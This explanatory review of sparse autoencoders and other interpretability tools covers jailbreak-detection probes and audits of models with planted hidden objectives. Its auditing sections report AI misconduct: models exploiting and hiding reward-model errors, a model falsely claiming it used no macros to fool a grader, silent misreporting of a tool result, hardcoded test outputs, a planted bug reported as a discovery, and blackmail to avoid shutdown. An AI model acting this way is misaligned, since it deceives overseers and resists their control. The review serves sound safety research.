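In a post on the forum LessWrong, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) from Google DeepMind's interpretability team describe a more practical task. They trained probes to detect whether a user wants something harmful from a chat version of Gemma-2-9B. Some of the 4,046 training prompts contained jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's refusals. The 3,850 shifted test prompts came from other datasets and included jailbreaks absent from training. Some test prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only for something harmless, such as putting it in capital letters.

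Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect both on prompts like those in training and on shifted ones. Probes on five or more features were also nearly perfect on the familiar prompts, but their performance dropped more on the shifted set. The team had expected the linear probes to win on familiar prompts and the feature probes to hold up better on shifted ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations helped, but the best single feature still did worse than the linear probe.

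The features did help in one way, by letting the team quickly discover that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team removed these differences before the comparison, which may have helped the linear probes by preventing them from learning shortcuts. The team thinks it could probably have found the differences without the features, given more time.

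After this project, the team shifted its effort away from improving sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues say the probing result alone would not have justified this shift. They also cite failures reported by Kantamneni, Wu and others, known defects such as absorption, and the scarcity of convincing successes after the field's large investment. They still expect autoencoders to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

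### Why raw activations have the advantage

An autoencoder's features can't contain information that the activation lacks. Write E for the encoder, so that the feature strengths are z = E(x). Any classifier g that works on the features is also a classifier on the activation:

g(z) = g(E(x))

The best possible classifier on the activation x is therefore at least as good as the best one on the features z, and better if the encoder discards relevant information. Suppose a property shifts the activation by one unit along a direction that no feature covers. A probe on the raw activation can separate the examples perfectly. But the autoencoder leaves the shift in its reconstruction error, so the feature strengths are the same with and without the property, and a probe on them does no better than chance. Peng and colleagues think this loss of information probably explains the negative results on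 detection.

But the argument concerns the best possible classifier, and most probes are linear. The encoder applies a ReLU or a similar nonlinearity, so a linear probe on the features can compute some things that a linear probe on the activation can't. In the smallest example of superposition, a ReLU could recover features that a linear readout only half captured. A good dictionary could in principle beat a linear probe in the same way. Kantamneni and colleagues partly covered this possibility by including nonlinear methods among the ordinary probes.

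The argument is also weak for small samples, because with 20 labelled examples, a few well-chosen numbers could be more useful than 3,500 that contain all the information. Experiments found that features didn't help even then, but this doesn't follow from the loss of information. Kantamneni and colleagues suggest that even a model's true features might give probes only a mild advantage.

The features may also match the model's concepts instead of the benchmark's. A commenter on the DeepMind post imagines a feature for "schmarmful" intent, which correlates at 0.98 with harmful intent as the benchmark defines it. A probe on this feature would score lower than one fitted to the benchmark's labels, even though the feature describes the model more accurately. Similarly, the feature for "F5 is mine" in Othello would have scored about 0.5 against labels for black discs. A low score would then not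 mean that the dictionary describes the model badly, but the dictionary still wouldn't help someone who needs to block harmful requests.

### Which concepts predict clicks

In all these tests, the researchers knew the concept and had labels for it. A publisher who wants to know what makes people click on headlines has a label for each headline, the number of clicks it received, but doesn't know which concepts to look for.

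In *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) developed a method for such questions. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) describes the method's three steps. First, an embedding model turns each text into a single vector, and a sparse autoencoder converts this vector into feature strengths. Second, a statistical model selects the features that best predict the outcome. Third, a language model describes each selected feature from the texts that activate it, and that description is the hypothesis.

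A common choice for the selection step is the lasso, a regression that minimises

Σ (y − β₀ − β₁z₁ − … − βₙzₙ)² + λ(|β₁| + … + |βₙ|)

Here y is the number of clicks, the sum runs over all headlines, and each β is the weight of one feature. The penalty sets most of the weights to zero, as the L1 penalty in an autoencoder does with most strengths. Raising λ leaves fewer features and so fewer hypotheses to name.

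Peng and colleagues list some of the concepts that autoencoders learned from text. Those from headlines include protests, "how to" questions, economic inequality and cats. Those from speeches in the US Congress include tax cuts for the wealthy, criticism of Congress for inaction, and people named Katie or Kathryn. Hardly anyone would have thought to train a probe for those names. The selection step matters because a concept can be new to the researcher without being interesting.

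As with protein stability, a probe trained directly on the outcome would merge all the causes, while the dictionary returns separate candidates that a person can read and dispute.

The researcher will report and act on the description, so she then has to test it. She can have a language model mark which new headlines fit the description, and check whether those headlines received more clicks. Suppose headlines that activate a feature are clicked 1.5 per cent of the time and all others 1.0 per cent. If the description fits every headline that activates the feature, but only 60 per cent of the headlines it fits activate the feature, the marked headlines will average 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 1.3 per cent. The description is then associated with a gain of 0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for the feature.

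The headlines in this test must be new, because some of the many features will predict clicks by chance. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses a different method, intended for economics and other social sciences. Its autoencoder learns features from a separate body of text, so the list of hypotheses is fixed before the researcher looks at her own data. She can then test the whole list with statistical methods designed for many hypotheses. The simplest method divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 10,000 features the threshold for each would be 0.000005 instead of 0.05.

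A description that passes still shows only an association. If a site posts its cat headlines at weekends, when readers click more on everything, "mentions cats" will predict clicks even if cats have no effect. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation* addresses this by including background variables, such as the day of the week, when it selects features. But the researcher has to specify these variables, so the method can correct only for alternative explanations she has already thought of.

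### The case for unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues argue in *Position* that sparse autoencoders should be used for this kind of task. They failed on tasks where the concept was already known, such as detecting it or steering towards it, but succeeded on tasks where the concept had to be found, such as finding what predicts clicks, or which concepts a language model represents while it adds two numbers. Someone who already knows the concept can use a probe or a prompt. A probe can't list the concepts that meet some criterion, but she can search a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for them.

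The distinction is useful and explains much of the record. But Peng and colleagues are not neutral, because the same five people wrote the hypothesis generation paper they cite as one of their two main examples of success.

The contrast between failures and successes may also partly reflect how strict the tests were. Researchers can label a known concept and measure how far a method falls short. For unknown concepts, nobody has a complete list of right answers, so a method can seem successful if it returns sensible-looking concepts. Held-out clicks are a reasonably strict test of whether a description predicts clicks, but they can't show how many better descriptions the method missed.

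The division between probes for known concepts and autoencoders for unknown ones is also less sharp than the slogan suggests. The full stops in the ChatGPT dataset were an unknown concept in Peng and colleagues' sense, since nobody had specified them beforehand, but an ordinary probe revealed them too. Peng and colleagues also concede that autoencoders increasingly do well on known concepts, especially when cost matters, and say they don't mean to rule out such uses.

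### A dispute about what the probing tests measured

The comments on the DeepMind post include an exchange with Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, about how much the negative results should count. The DeepMind researchers distinguished three hopes for autoencoders: that they would find things nobody had thought to look for, that they would represent concepts crisply, and that they would break activations down completely. They meant the probing experiments to test the last two. They think the first "remains promising" but is a weaker claim on its own.

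Marks replied that the experiments didn't test those two hopes either. He argued that they tested whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a small number of sensible concepts. Even if an autoencoder split activations perfectly into concepts that people understand, a probe on a few of its features might not generalise better than an ordinary probe.

The DeepMind researchers replied that the size of the gap was still informative. They would have accepted a feature probe that came close to the linear probe, but thought a clear gap suggested that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concept. This is a fair reply for harmful intent, where a linear probe was nearly perfect and even the best single feature fell short. But the gap doesn't show whether the autoencoder missed a concept that the model has, or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent and the linear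 probe combined many others. Smith and colleagues mention both possibilities themselves.

Marks also described a use for cases where a researcher knows the concept but can't obtain data that isolate it. This use doesn't fit neatly into either of Peng and colleagues' groups. Suppose a classifier predicts people's professions from their biographies, and in the training data all the nurses are women and all the professors are men. The researcher knows that gender is a problem, but no labelled example separates it from profession, as in the earlier case where A and B were equal in every labelled example.

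A dictionary can help here because it is trained on general text, in which gender and profession vary separately. If it has distinct features for gender and profession, the researcher can read the feature descriptions and remove the gender features from the classifier. Marks and his colleagues did this on a dataset of biographies. Marks expects such uses to account for most of the value of interpretability, with perhaps 35 per cent coming from finding unanticipated problems.

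The evidence for this use is still thin. Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well, so the task was easier than he had thought. Another commenter doubted that the situation would arise often, because a researcher willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could put that work into collecting better data. That objection is strong for biographies, since anyone can write one about a male nurse, but weaker for untested proteins, because getting the missing examples requires laboratory work.

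By the end of the exchange, the two sides agreed on quite a lot. A member of the DeepMind team compared autoencoders to clustering, as an unsupervised technique that makes partial sense of activations without recovering the directions the model uses. Marks said he had always treated autoencoders this way. The DeepMind researcher added that it was unclear whether autoencoders generate better hypotheses than methods that require fewer resources, including some that don't use the model's internals.

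### Concepts with many instances

Most of the tests so far treat a concept as present or absent. *MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) studies six concepts that have many instances: animals, countries, vehicles, plants, days and years. A good representation of "animals" should make a model write only about animals, but it should cover fish and birds as well as dogs.

They compared ten methods for locating a concept in the activations of four language models. For each method, they drew random points from the region it found, pushed the model's activation towards each point, and rated the resulting text. The overall score, from 0 to 2, is the harmonic mean of the three *AxBench* ratings and a diversity rating. The table gives the scores of four approaches on the days of the week.

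| Model | Prompting | Principal components | Mixture of factor analysers | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.86 | 1.80 | 1.34 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.87 | 1.79 | 1.51 | 1.31 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.86 | 1.78 | 0.32 | 1.40 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 1.80 | 1.70 | 1.55 | 0.54 |

The autoencoder does poorly on most of the models, but the comparison is uneven. Appapogu and colleagues centred the region for principal components on the average activation of the concept's examples, but the autoencoder's region on zero. They found that much of the advantage of the best methods came from this centre rather than from the directions. On Gemma-3-1B, points scattered at random around the average scored 1.39 over all six concepts, compared with 0.99 for the autoencoder. An autoencoder region with the same centre might do much better.

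Principal components used no labels within the concept, but they also relied on people to choose the concept and collect sentences about it. The autoencoder and the mixture of factor analysers, which describes activations as several clusters that each vary in a few directions, learned from general text. The researchers used labelled examples only to choose which features or cluster to use. The mixture beat the autoencoder on three of the four models and lost badly on the fourth. Unsupervised decomposition therefore doesn't require a sparse autoencoder, but no alternative was reliably better here. All six concepts were known in advance, so *MAXBENCH* supports Peng and colleagues' claim about known concepts but doesn't test their claim about unknown ones.

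### Discovery by retrieval

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Retrieval is Enough*, asking whether an autoencoder finds anything that searching its training data couldn't. Their method, HARP, requires no training. It stores 26 million activations from about 3,900 documents, along with the text surrounding each activation, and lets a language model search them.

To explain an activation a, the language model retrieves the stored activations most similar to it and reads their texts. If many of the texts are about music, it averages the relevant activations, scales the average to length 1, and calls the result u, a direction for music. It then removes that direction from the activation:

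a′ = a − (a·u)u

For example, if a is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), then a′ is (0, 4). The model searches again with a′, finds the next theme, then repeats the process. HARP therefore also splits an activation into parts without labels, but it finds the parts separately for each activation instead of learning one dictionary for all of them.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested HARP on 200 summaries of congressional bills and 200 Wikipedia passages, from datasets that Movva and colleagues had used to evaluate autoencoders. Each method received only the average activation of a passage, not the text, and had to identify the passage's five main concepts. They also tested Gemma models that other researchers had fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without stating it. The third method they compared is an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about activations.

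| Task | HARP | Sparse autoencoder | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concepts of a passage | Best on coverage and importance | Lower | Lower |
| Detecting ten known *AxBench* concepts (ROC-AUC) | 0.892 | 0.704 | 0.877 |
| Secret word (share guessed, including close guesses) | 73% | 51% | 80% |

The tasks in the first and last rows require finding an unknown concept. Peng and colleagues expect autoencoders to do best on such tasks, but the autoencoder lost on both. This is the most serious evidence against the claim that autoencoders are the right tool for discovery. It is not evidence against discovery without labels, since HARP uses no labels for these two tasks.

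The comparison has some weaknesses. HARP's answers draw on the retrieved texts themselves, while the autoencoder's depend on descriptions written in advance, which *AxBench* had already shown to be unreliable. Letting the language model read the texts that activate each feature would show how much of the gap comes from poor descriptions. HARP also did badly on the bills at first because its database contained few legal documents, a problem Balasubramanian and Feizi fixed by adding some. They rightly count this flexibility as an advantage, but the general-purpose autoencoder got no legal text to make up for its own gaps. Movva and colleagues, by contrast, had trained their autoencoder on the dataset under study.

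Discovery is also easier for the passages than it was for the headlines. Anyone can find the main concepts of a bill by reading it, which is how the human annotators produced the reference answers. Finding out what makes headlines popular requires comparing thousands of them on the same list of concepts. A dictionary makes this possible because it gives every headline strengths for the same numbered features. HARP would have to run its language model once for each headline and then work out which of its descriptions mean the same thing. It could instead run once, starting from the difference between the average activations of popular and unpopular headlines and removing one theme at a time, but Balasubramanian and Feizi did not try this.

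## Auditing a language model for an objective nobody has named

A language model may have a flaw that its developers haven't thought of, such as a hidden objective that shapes its answers. Auditors can't train a probe for a property nobody has named, but they can question the model, search its training data, or examine its activations without labels. Researchers compare these approaches by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors to find it without telling them what it is.

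### A model trained to please its grader

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set up a test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, using a weakness in how developers train chat models. Training pushes the language model towards answers that a second network, called a reward model, scores highly. Reward models make mistakes, so a language model can learn to exploit them instead of giving good answers.

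*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how the model, a version of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, acquired its objective. Marks and colleagues first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and others harmful, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal that it was doing so.

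The auditors had to find the general objective, which was to exploit known errors in reward models. A probe for unnecessary chocolate would detect only one of that objective's 47 symptoms, and an auditor would have no reason to build such a probe.

Four teams of human auditors took part in the test, which included both black-box access, where a team can only query the model, and white-box access, where it can also inspect the model's internals. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective. Four teams are too few to show which tools made the difference, and people who have learned the objective can't repeat the test.

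### Features or training data

Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore gave the same task to an automated agent in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025). The agent was a language model that could chat with the target, search the target's training data by meaning, and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It often failed because it fixed on an early hypothesis and stopped looking for others. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

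In one run, the interpretability tools led the agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and the agent confirmed this by questioning the model. The agent still had to connect bottled water to reward models. Bricken and colleagues found that both the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were key to success.

These two sources of evidence overlapped more than they appear to. Agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the audited model, but failed with one trained on text without the documents about the invented study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues worry that the first autoencoder may have worked as a complicated search engine for those documents. This fits the theory described earlier that a dictionary of limited size mainly recovers concepts that are frequent in its training data.

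A repeat of the audit used a newer agent and a sparse autoencoder trained only on generic text. The autoencoder's features did not reliably improve the success rate, whether or not the agent could also search the training data. The features revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea of errors in reward models.

Searching the right data worked very well without any features. Agents that could search only the first-stage data, which contained the invented study, often typed "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could search all the training data did worse because they looked mainly in the later stages, where they assumed the problem came from. For this model, success depended mostly on the training data, whether agents searched it directly or the dictionary had learned from it.

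### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues tested many more models, 56 in total. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained two models on example conversations and two on documents describing the behaviour. Within each pair, one model received stronger training against confessing than the other.

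The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model, and it usually had one additional tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the behaviour. It made 16 attempts on each model, or 896 per tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
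| Model made to write the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Opening words forced on the model's answers, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper model writes many varied prompts, runs them all and returns the results. Without the helper, the agent used these methods badly or not at all. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs where that tool was available.

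Five tools read or changed activations: a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle, two kinds of steering, and the logit lens, which reads word predictions from a middle layer. None matched the three best query-only tools. Their average effect depended on how the model had learned its behaviour and how hard it was to make the model confess.

| Behaviour learned from | Training against confessing | Average change with a white-box tool |
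|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

Over all 56 models, these changes nearly cancel out. However, honesty steering lowers the average considerably, because it often made models admit to faults they didn't have, which led the agent to pursue false leads. The other four white-box tools improved on ordinary chat by only about 3 points on average, compared with 22.5 points for the best query-only tool.

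Sparse autoencoder features helped the agent most with a model that criticised AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. In the version that was trained on documents and had the weaker concealment, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder. The features concerned AI governance and criticism of government, and led the agent to ask the model about AI policy. But the agent succeeded in 14 attempts with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two query-only tools.

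The comparison somewhat disadvantages the activation-reading tools. The autoencoder, the oracle and the logit lens all read activations from 50 generic prompts, while the helper could tailor its prompts to a hint from the agent. Activations from generic prompts may not reveal a behaviour that appears only in special circumstances. One model, for example, gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped the agent find this behaviour. When the helper had the model write users' messages, the model wrote as users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Reading features on the helper's prompts would be a fairer test of what activations can add.

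### Descriptions in ordinary language

Some newer methods skip the dictionary and have a language model describe an activation in words. In a natural language autoencoder (NLA), one copy of the audited model, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training lowers the squared error:

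loss = ‖activation − reconstructor(verbaliser(activation))‖²

Like a sparse autoencoder's training, this step needs no labels. But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, the verbaliser produced nonsense. They therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. Each summary listed Claude's guesses at the features a language model would use to predict what came after a piece of text. Claude saw only the text, so the summaries aren't labels for the activations, but they influence what kinds of things the verbaliser describes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) bases its critique of the method partly on this first stage.

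The descriptions let the reconstructor explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations after the first stage, and 60 to 80 per cent after the second. They also became more informative about facts the researchers could check.

A false description can still produce a good reconstruction, because the two copies could develop a private code in which a false statement stands for something else. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found such codes consistently in synthetic experiments where the right answers were known. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them in their NLAs, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely harmed the reconstruction. But this test might miss a code made of false claims, because a paraphrase would normally preserve those claims.

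The descriptions contain many false claims. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring positions were more likely to be true. These checks only cover claims about the text, and nobody can check claims about the model's own reasoning in the same way.

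Activation oracles, which answer questions about activations, use more supervision. Their training includes questions whose answers researchers know from the text that produced the activation. Some of this training requires no human labels. In *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026), the oracle predicts the surrounding text in 37.5 per cent of the training examples, and the model's responses or next step of reasoning in another 25 per cent. The remaining 37.5 per cent concern the user.

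Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, report that activation oracles match or exceed the best earlier interpretability methods on auditing tests. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, warn that the oracles hallucinate and give vague answers. An oracle may also reconstruct the input text from the activation and answer from that, which makes its success hard to interpret. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a partial remedy for hallucination, sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree often enough. Sampling wouldn't help with a concept the oracle never puts into words, and *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts.

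*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that reading activations can tell an auditor more than reading the transcript only about information that the model holds and the input doesn't contain, such as a secret learned in fine-tuning. A hidden objective is this kind of information. In practice, a description of activations may also help with information that is in the text but hard to notice. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested how well the language model Qwen3-8B could identify attributes such as an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, the model answered more accurately when given descriptions of a few activations than when given the text itself.

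When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the hidden-objective audit, NLAs succeeded where sparse autoencoders had not. Typically, the auditing agent first got the model to show one of its odd habits, such as adding chocolate to a recipe. It then read the NLA's descriptions of the answer, some of which connected the habit to known biases of reward models. Some agents found the objective this way without access to the training data. NLAs also helped agents that could search all the training data. They did not help agents that could search only the first-stage data, which were already doing well.

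Three details make this result less impressive. First, the verbaliser started as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already held information about the invented study, although an auditor with access to a model can always make such a copy. Second, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. At a later layer, their NLAs described particular biases but never mentioned reward models, so an auditor who didn't know the answer would have had to try several layers. Third, the researchers changed the earlier study's grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, which they had found the old rules undervalued. This change may have favoured NLAs.

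### Words that a model is ready to produce

Gurnee and colleagues use the model's own vocabulary to name directions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in an activation would affect the words the model produces, now or later in the text. For each layer, they compute a matrix

J = average of ∂(final activation at position t′) / ∂(activation at position t), for t′ ≥ t

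over many positions and 1,000 prompts. Averaging keeps the effects that are typical across contexts and removes those peculiar to one prompt. To read an activation, they multiply it by J, rescale the result, and multiply that by W, the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into a score for each word.

Each word therefore has its own direction, given by a row of the product WJ. This direction works like a probe's weights, but it comes from the model's computation rather than labelled examples. It also has a name from the start, unlike a sparse autoencoder's feature.

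The vocabulary limits what the lens can show. A concept that takes two words, such as "prompt injection" (instructions hidden in text that a model processes), appears as two entries. A concept that nobody has a word for may not appear recognisably at all. In roughly the first third of the layers, the results are noisy and mostly unreadable.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that these directions identify a small set of representations that the model can report on and use for flexible reasoning. When they suppressed this set, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. They don't claim that all misbehaviour depends on these representations, because a well-practised behaviour might run automatically without them.

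In the model with the hidden objective, "reward" and "bias" were often among the 25 highest-ranked words at the start of its answers, even for neutral questions such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared on any prompt in a comparison model without the objective. The simpler logit lens found neither word when applied to the model with the objective. This is strong evidence that the objective affects what the model encodes on ordinary prompts. But Gurnee and colleagues knew which two words to count, and most of the top-ranked words were ordinary for a chatbot, such as "chat" and "assistant".

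### Anthropic's audits before release

AI developers publish system cards, which report the tests they ran on a new model. Anthropic used NLAs in its 2026 audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview to suggest explanations for strange behaviour. Anthropic's own researchers wrote the accounts of this work and chose which cases to present.

In the most convincing case, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript where the model answered in Russian, Russian came up in the NLA's descriptions long before the answer began, and even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when "vodka" was replaced with "champagne". The auditors suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and they then found such examples in the training data.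 The descriptions led them to this cause, which they hadn't needed to think of beforehand.

In another case, the auditors rigged a calculation tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Opus 4.6 used the tool but reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool. To test this hypothesis, the researchers traced how sparse autoencoder features influenced the output, and found that features for "ends with 91" were already active on the original problem.

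The evidence from Mythos Preview is harder to verify. The model was told not to use macros in a script, but it used one and added a line declaring that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions presented this line as a way to mislead a grader. The script itself showed that the line was false, so the descriptions added only a motive.

Anthropic's researchers also used NLAs to look for signs that a model recognises a test without mentioning it. They described 50 random positions in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description referred to an evaluation. They flagged 4 per cent of ordinary coding sessions and more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its output. The rate doesn't measure how strongly the model suspects a test, because describing more positions per transcript would raise it. But the rate tended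 to fall when the researchers made the prompts more realistic, as it should if the method works.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether such recognition affects behaviour, using a scenario in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive to avoid shutdown. With the activations intact, the model mentioned that it was in a test in 71 per cent of runs and attempted blackmail in none of 180. They then removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". Mentions of a test fell to 3 per cent, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds. An auditor who read only the original answers would have missed this tendency.

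They also applied the lens to transcripts from the audits of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. In one transcript, the model failed to find a bug in some software, then decided to plant one and report it as a discovery. The lens ranked "panic" highly when the model switched to this plan, and ranked "fake" highly before the model wrote anything about deception.

A separate exercise tested Anthropic's auditing process as a whole. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) report that a person working with an automated agent identified all three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The three saboteur models were not trained to conceal their sabotage, so they were much easier to identify than a model with a hidden objective would be.

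### Features with harmless names

An auditor reading a long list of features is likely to examine one labelled "deception" and skip one labelled "recipes". The autoencoder tool in *AuditBench* takes the top 50 features at each position of 50 prompts, so with 20 positions per prompt it would start from 50,000 entries. If a harmful behaviour depends on features with harmless names, the auditor could miss it even when the list contains all the evidence.

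In *AuditBench*, agents sometimes had directly relevant evidence but still failed to identify a model's behavior. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating. The same problem occurred with evidence other than features. Another model became increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agents mistook this for sycophancy even though summaries of its conversations described it plainly.

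The successful cases don't answer the objection, because any auditor would notice words such as "fake" and "fraud". When Gurnee and colleagues examined a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, they counted words from a list of deception-related words they had drawn up beforehand. That count can't measure how many relevant but innocent-looking words the list left out.

Auditors can reduce the problem by checking whether a feature fits the input. "Russian" is a harmless name, but it was suspicious in the language-switching case because nothing in the prompt had yet suggested Russian. Auditors can also start from an odd behaviour and read the activations where it occurs, as the NLA agents did with chocolate. A description that would mean little in a long list may then explain the behaviour. The second method works only if the auditor has already noticed something odd.

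An auditor who has noticed nothing unusual can still compare the model with an earlier version and rank features or words by how much they changed, whatever their names. "Reward" would stand out on an arithmetic question because it never ranks highly in the earlier version. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that an NLA trained for one model still works well on lightly fine-tuned versions of it, so an auditor could use the same NLA on both. She still needs a version without the flaw, and a flaw acquired early in training would be present in both models. Ordinary fine-tuning also makes many harmless changes, so she would have to work out which ones matter.

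## Tests against known answers and random baselines

A sparse autoencoder is trained only to rebuild activations from a few features, and it could do this with features that match nothing in the model. Yet auditors and biologists often treat those features as parts of the model they are studying. Whether the features match is hard to check on a real model, because nobody has a list of the true ones. Researchers can instead build artificial activations from features they chose and see whether an autoencoder finds them. They can also fix some of an autoencoder's parts at random values and see whether it scores any worse.

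### Synthetic activations with 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran both kinds of test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. For the synthetic test, they drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding about 20 of them, with strengths that varied around 1. They gave the autoencoders 3,200 features and a target of 20 active at a time, matching how the data was made.

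The comparison covered four dictionary designs. TopK and BatchTopK appeared earlier, and the Evo 2 dictionary uses BatchTopK. JumpReLU, which Gemma Scope uses, gives each feature a learned threshold and sets any score below it to zero. Matryoshka trains several nested dictionaries at once, so the first few features have to rebuild the activation without the rest.

| Design | True features recovered, equal frequencies | True features recovered, unequal frequencies |
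|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

In the version with equal frequencies, every feature was active on 0.625 per cent of inputs. BatchTopK's dictionary contained a close match (a cosine above 0.8) for only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. The data did not cause this failure, because they satisfy the uniqueness condition described earlier and TopK recovered nearly all the directions. Yet the three designs that failed still explained about 67 per cent of the variance, which many researchers would consider a reasonably good result.

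Good reconstruction is weak evidence here because 3,200 directions cover a space of 100 dimensions quite densely. Suppose a dictionary held 3,200 random directions. The one closest to a given activation would typically have a cosine of about 0.34 with it, and so account for 0.34², or about 12 per cent, of its squared length. The direction closest to the remainder would account for about 12 per cent of that, and so on. After 20 steps, 0.88²⁰, or about 8 per cent, would be left. A careful search could therefore explain roughly 90 per cent of the variance with 20 features unrelated to the true ones.

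These synthetic features were independent, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues also tested the four designs on a synthetic benchmark with correlated features. With 20 active features, the average cosine between a true direction and its best match was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others, while all four explained at least 77 per cent of the variance.

However, TopK doesn't always perform best. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) built activations with 768 dimensions and about 60 active features, and varied the number of true features. The table shows the average cosine between true and learned directions when all features are equally frequent and each true direction is matched to its own learned direction.

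| True features | ReLU autoencoder | TopK autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

Random directions would score up to about 0.14, so TopK learned almost nothing in the last row. The two studies differ in dimension, number of active features, and perhaps training time, so it isn't clear why TopK did so well in one and so badly in the other. Nobody knows how many features a real model has or how often each is active, so nobody can say which row of such a table applies to it.

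### Why rare features disappear

In the version with unequal frequencies, some features were active on 6.3 per cent of inputs and others on about one in 316,000. Korznikov and colleagues chose this range to imitate the long tail of rare features in dictionaries for real models. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance and recovered mainly the most frequent features.

With these frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of features supply about 55 per cent of all feature activity. The least common 57 per cent, the share TopK missed, supply about 1.4 per cent, so learning all of them would barely reduce the autoencoder's training error. This agrees with the theory of Peng and colleagues, in which a dictionary of limited size recovers the most common features first.

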